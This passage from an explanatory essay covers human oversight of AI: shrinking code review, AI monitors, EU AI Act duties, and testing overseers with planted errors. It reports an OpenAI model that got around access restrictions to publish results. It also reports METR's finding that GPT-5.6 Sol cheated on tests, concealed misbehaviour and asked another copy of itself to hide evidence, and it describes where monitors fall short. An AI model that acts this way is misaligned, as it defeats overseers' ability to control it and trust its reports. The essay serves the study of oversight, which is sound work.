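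The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company moved much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
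| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. Human reviewers wrote comments on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the original 100, but the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

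Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers reverted no larger a share of all changes than before, and they didn't rush to fix AI-written code in the two weeks after merging it. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that it doesn't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. Another possible explanation is that human review had never caught many serious defects at this company.

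Other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public records from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

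Human review had become the constraint on how fast Anthropic could produce code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is hard to avoid when writing speeds up and review doesn't. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, writing it ten times as fast cuts the total from 5 hours to 1.4. To get much faster than that, a company has to spend less time on review.

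### How OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited internal use and monitored it. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to reach its goal.

In one test, the user told the model to report its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to publish them, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to block outside access. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

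In another case, each action could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Permission prompts are poorly suited to this problem because they ask about one action at a time. OpenAI responded in several steps:

1. It paused internal access to the model.
2. It turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long jobs.
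3. It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
4. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.
5. It restored limited access and kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

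Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time oversight*, in which someone stops or corrects a particular output, from *systemic oversight*, in which someone redesigns or retrains the system to prevent future harm. OpenAI did both. The pause was relatively easy because few people depended on the model, much as a rover team can leave its rover standing for a day. A company might hesitate longer to pause a model that millions of customers were using.

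OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its own model, and it didn't publish the number of incidents or false alarms. In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* later gave this attack as a reason for further strengthening OpenAI's safeguards.

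### Judging work you couldn't have done

A developer may have a whole program in front of her and still be unable to tell whether it is secure, whereas the SUPERMAN operator could see whether the nut had come off. Gaube and colleagues write that a person can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to take it. A stop button gives the developer that control, but she may still not know when to use it.

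Some work is much easier to check than to do. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Experts can also check mathematical proofs they couldn't have found. OpenAI says its long-running model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and mathematicians can go through the argument line by line. A claim that a program has no security holes is harder to check, because a reviewer who finds none may have missed them.

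Tests can help supervisors, but an agent can pass a test without doing the job, so its scores can greatly overstate its ability. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

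NUT-OFF could also report a false success, but it could not hide the error from the operator's camera. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that in one of the incidents inside OpenAI it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work may therefore miss the misbehaviour she most needs to know about.

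METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse ones. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is therefore difficult to interpret without detailed access to how a company trains and monitors its models. METR had only partial access, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

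### Using AI to supervise AI

An AI model can read every action an agent takes. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143, and the check did as well late in a session as at the start. A model might also help with work that the supervisor doesn't fully understand. She might never find a security hole by herself, but if the model points to a line and shows how it fails, she may be able to confirm the problem in a few minutes.

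But somebody has to supervise the assistant too. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constant prompts, but points out that this one still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

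Keeping the human prompts alongside the automated check would barely have helped, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. If human and software mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Mistakes could overlap even more between an agent and a monitor built from similar models, since both may miss the same flaw. The Patriot crews had this problem when two similar radars displayed the same false missile.

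One reply is that people can supervise an assistant without watching it all the time, by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, did this by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened its check, the proportion of attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second test included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the check to known attacks.

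Planting errors is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, and METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model to make that reasoning look better. Such training could teach a model to omit its real intentions, which would give monitors less to detect.

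People still have to decide which of an agent's work to check themselves. Users rejected plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that they think harder about plans, even if some of those rejections were matters of taste. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. A company might let an AI reviewer approve a spelling correction but require a person to review any change that affects payments, however small.

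## Laws that require human oversight, and tests of whether it works

A software company can usually decide which parts of an AI agent's work a person should check. But the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act doesn't cover military weapons, and it leaves driverless cars mostly to separate vehicle laws.

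For example, a university might buy software to mark written exam answers and have one of its examiners oversee the marking. The Act calls the company that developed the software the *provider* and the university the *deployer*.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy.

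The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify some for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For example, the marking software might hold every mark until the examiner releases it, and the manual might limit how many answers she checks in an hour.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do:

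| Ability | What it could mean for the examiner |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | She knows that it marks factual answers well but misjudges unusual arguments |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a mark because it is already on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether "80%" is the student's mark or the software's confidence in it |
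| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can change a mark or grade the answer herself |
| Stop the system in a safe state | She can press a button that holds back the marks without losing any answers |

The provider has to make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", and people can disagree about what that requires. The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

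A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

### What the university must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the university. The university must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell students that AI is involved in marking their work. If it has reason to think the software is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

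"Support" could be the most expensive of these requirements, because it presumably includes time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI marking system. The participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers were studying how people approach the task, not recommending a time limit. But Article 26 doesn't specify a minimum time, and a university could appoint a competent, trained examiner with full authority to change marks and still set the same limit.

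### When the duties apply

Providers and deployers originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The reasons given in the regulation are delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Other parts of the Act already apply, including transparency rules that took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

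Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a provider that first sells its marking software in November 2027 could keep selling that version without complying with Article 14. If the provider later redesigned the software to give examiners better controls, the full requirements might apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

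### Four ways to be an overseer in name only

The law requires human oversight to be "effective" but doesn't define the term. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome. The examiner lacks it if the software emails marks to students before she sees them, or if she can only add a comment for a committee that meets after graduation.

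*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. An examiner lacks it if they can see the mark but not the student's answer, or if they can read the answer but don't know the subject.

An overseer with *self-control* is in charge of her own actions. Faas and colleagues give fatigue and drunkenness as examples of how she can lose it. An overseer who loses self-control may also fail the first two conditions, since an examiner who has fallen asleep can neither notice a wrong mark nor change it.

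Finally, *fitting intentions* means being willing to do the job properly. If the university pays the examiner by the number of answers she approves, she has a reason to stop looking for errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

Articles 14 and 26 deal mostly with the first two conditions. An employer can give examiners authority and training, but neither makes a tired or indifferent examiner read more carefully.

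The four conditions help to find out why oversight has failed, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will work. If the examiner misses a wrong mark, one can always say that she didn't have enough epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say that the amount of knowledge and power she needs depends on the context. An employer would therefore have to test her in that context to find out whether she has enough.

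### The case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. Governments have used algorithms that caused serious injustices, and many laws now permit such algorithms as long as a person oversees them. Lawmakers assume that people can do this. If they can't, the rule makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it without fixing the original problem.

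The marking software might give low marks to good answers written in unusual English. When students complain, the university replies that an examiner checks every mark, but she has 15 seconds per answer and misses most of the wrong marks. The university can then keep the software and blame her for each wrong mark, whereas without her it might have had to defend the software itself.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash partly fits this description, since only Uber's operator faced criminal charges. She deserved some of the blame, but an operator who is partly at fault can still receive too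 much of it.

Operators may not feel responsible for what they are blamed for. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash. An organisation that appoints an overseer mainly to have someone accountable may therefore find that the person doesn't feel accountable.

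*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a person to make an AI system sound safe, much as a company "greenwashes" a product to make it sound good for the environment. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

They also see a legal incentive to include a person in the process. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so they may not apply if a person is involved somewhere. The EU's highest court has limited this gap in at least one case, cited by Baum and Laux, by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. This suggests that a company can't always avoid the rule by having an employee act on the score.

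Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that decision systems, unlike robots, don't contain a control loop at all. An exam mark, for example, goes to the student and doesn't normally return to the software. This criticism is fair if nobody learns from the marks. But if the examiner notices that the software misreads a certain kind of answer and has the provider fix it, information from the marks does feed back into the system.

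An analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails, because some combinations outperformed both.

### The defenders' reply

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They conclude that organisations should design oversight as carefully as the system it is meant to control. Somebody has to assign the role, train people for it, and decide who does what.

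They divide the work among several groups, so no single person would have to notice everything. At the university, an examiner could correct individual marks, the provider's engineers could look for patterns across thousands of answers, and a compliance officer could order changes if the software broke the rules.

They also offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement. It covers what could go wrong with the task, which signals the overseer will see, how often she checks them, when she should intervene, and whether she has the authority to do so. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, so the template can expose flaws before anyone uses a system. But its designers tested it themselves, on paper, and didn't measure whether it helped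 overseers catch more errors.

When a check happens can matter as much as who does it. Baum and Laux distinguish a review that can still change a decision from one that can only improve later decisions. If the university releases marks at once and audits a sample each month, the audit may not help this year's students. If it holds the marks for a week, the same audit can correct them before release. Baum and Laux also warn about giving one person two roles, since an examiner who helps to produce a mark and then oversees it is partly checking her own work.

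With limited time, participants in the marking workshops preferred to check borderline cases or the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. This should find more errors per hour than reading everything quickly, but it will miss a badly wrong mark that is far from any grade boundary and on a kind of answer that everyone trusts the AI to mark.

### Testing with planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight complies with the law. One is for an auditor to use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has warned the overseer about over-trusting the AI. This takes few resources, but it doesn't show that the overseer would notice a fault. Uber's operator in Tempe had a brake pedal, training and instructions to watch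 the road, so she would have passed such a checklist.

The alternative is to test people on the job and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the system correctly. For exam marking, a test could work like this:

1. A panel of experts agrees on the right marks for a set of real answers.
2. The testers change some of the marks and mix these answers into the examiner's normal work. She knows that tests take place but not when.
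3. The software records which marks she changes and how long she takes.
4. The testers remove the planted errors before any marks reach students.

The *detection rate* is the share of planted errors that the examiner corrects. An examiner who changed every mark would score 100 per cent, so the testers also need the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct marks that she changes.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem in signal detection, a theory that separates how well people can tell good from bad outputs from how ready they are to object. Its standard measure is

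d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. Suppose two examiners each check the marks on 500 answers, and 50 of those marks have planted errors. The first corrects 45 errors but also changes 100 of the 450 correct marks, which gives her a d′ of 2.0. The second corrects 40 errors and changes 5 correct marks, which gives her a d′ of 3.1. The second examiner is better at telling right marks from wrong ones, although the first catches more errors because she objects more often.

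Time to intervene matters most for sudden faults. If the software loads the wrong marking scheme and sends out 20 marks a minute, an examiner who takes six minutes to stop it lets through 120 incorrect marks. Testers should report her slowest response times as well as her average, because one very late response could do more damage than many slightly slow ones.

### When faults are rare

Without planted errors, a test of a good system can be almost worthless. Suppose the software makes one serious error in every 500 answers, and an auditor watches the examiner check 200. The chance that those answers contain no serious error is

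(499/500)²⁰⁰ = 0.67

An examiner who approved everything without reading it would therefore make no mistakes in two tests out of three. Even if a test contained one error and she caught it, that would be only weak evidence that she was careful rather than lucky.

An examiner with a detection rate of 95 per cent has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all of n errors. That falls below 5 per cent when n reaches 59. If she catches 59 out of 59, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that her true rate is above 95 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, along with how many ordinary answers would contain that many errors on average:

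| Detection rate to be shown | Errors she must catch without a miss | Ordinary answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 14,500 |
| 95% | 59 | 29,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 149,500 |

At one minute each, 29,500 answers would take almost 500 hours. With an error planted in every tenth answer, the auditor could finish the same test in about 10 hours.

The test would still be hard to pass, because an examiner who catches 97 per cent of errors would miss at least one of the 59 about five times out of six. A fairer test would include more errors and allow a few misses. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot, which is unlikely.

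Planting so many errors could also make the test overestimate how well an examiner does on an ordinary day, because she has more reason to stay alert when she finds a mistake in one answer in ten than when she finds one in 500. The university could instead spread the planted errors over a year. If she checks 20,000 answers in that time, the software will make about 40 serious errors, and 100 planted ones would raise the error rate only from 0.2 to about 0.7 per cent.

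Planted errors also can't easily test for unfairness. Suppose the software takes one mark out of twenty from most students who write in a second language. Each score might look reasonable on its own, and an examiner could approve them all without missing an obvious mistake. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare averages across large groups of students. Langer and colleagues add that people define fairness in several ways, which no system can satisfy all at once, so testers may not agree on what counts as an error.

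Empirical tests need people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since a software update or a new examiner could make an old result irrelevant. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running an experiment if a checklist's answers aren't clear enough.

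### Standards and official guidance

In 2025 Langer and colleagues reported that standards for human oversight were still unfinished. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a framework for trustworthy AI, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee draft stage. Langer and colleagues warned that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies wouldn't know what to do.

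Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced a guideline on Article 14. The EU's 2026 regulation gives the Commission the task of writing guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after selling them, with an optional template. Such monitoring could help regulators learn whether oversight works in practice, if providers report how often overseers intervene and how often they miss something.

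A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. If the standard on oversight consists only of checklist items, a provider could be presumed to comply even if no one has measured whether overseers catch errors.
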